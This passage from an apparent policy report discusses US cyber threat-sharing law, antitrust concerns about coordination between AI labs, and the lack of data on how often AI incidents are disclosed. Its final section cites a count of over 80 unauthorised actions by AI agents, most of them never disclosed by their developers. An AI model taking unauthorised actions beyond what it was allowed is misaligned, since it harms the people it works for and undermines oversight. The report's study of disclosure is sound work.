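Even the existing legal protection has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The Act now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Business groups say that Gold Eagle depends on the Act. But the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on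 how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Legal protection may therefore matter less than its supporters claim, at least over a few weeks.

#### Competition

Companies that admit a fault risk losing customers to rivals, and they also worry about antitrust law. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers had warned that coordination between large laboratories could count as restricting output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. The warning applies much more strongly to an agreement to slow development than to an email about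 a jailbreak, but a cautious lawyer may be unwilling to decide where the line falls.

### How much gets through

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often organisations share information about AI threats and incidents. MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum report that sharing happens but give no frequency, and the White House declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle. ATLAS gained 24 case studies between September 2025 and EC-Council's count. These are useful examples, but they don't show how many incidents organisations could have shared.

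The only estimate of the gap comes from the TechRadar contributor, who personally counted over 80 unauthorised actions by agents, of which developers had disclosed roughly 30. If the tally is right, well over half of these incidents stayed private, even though the subject was in the news almost every week. A proper count would require companies to report the incidents they haven't disclosed.
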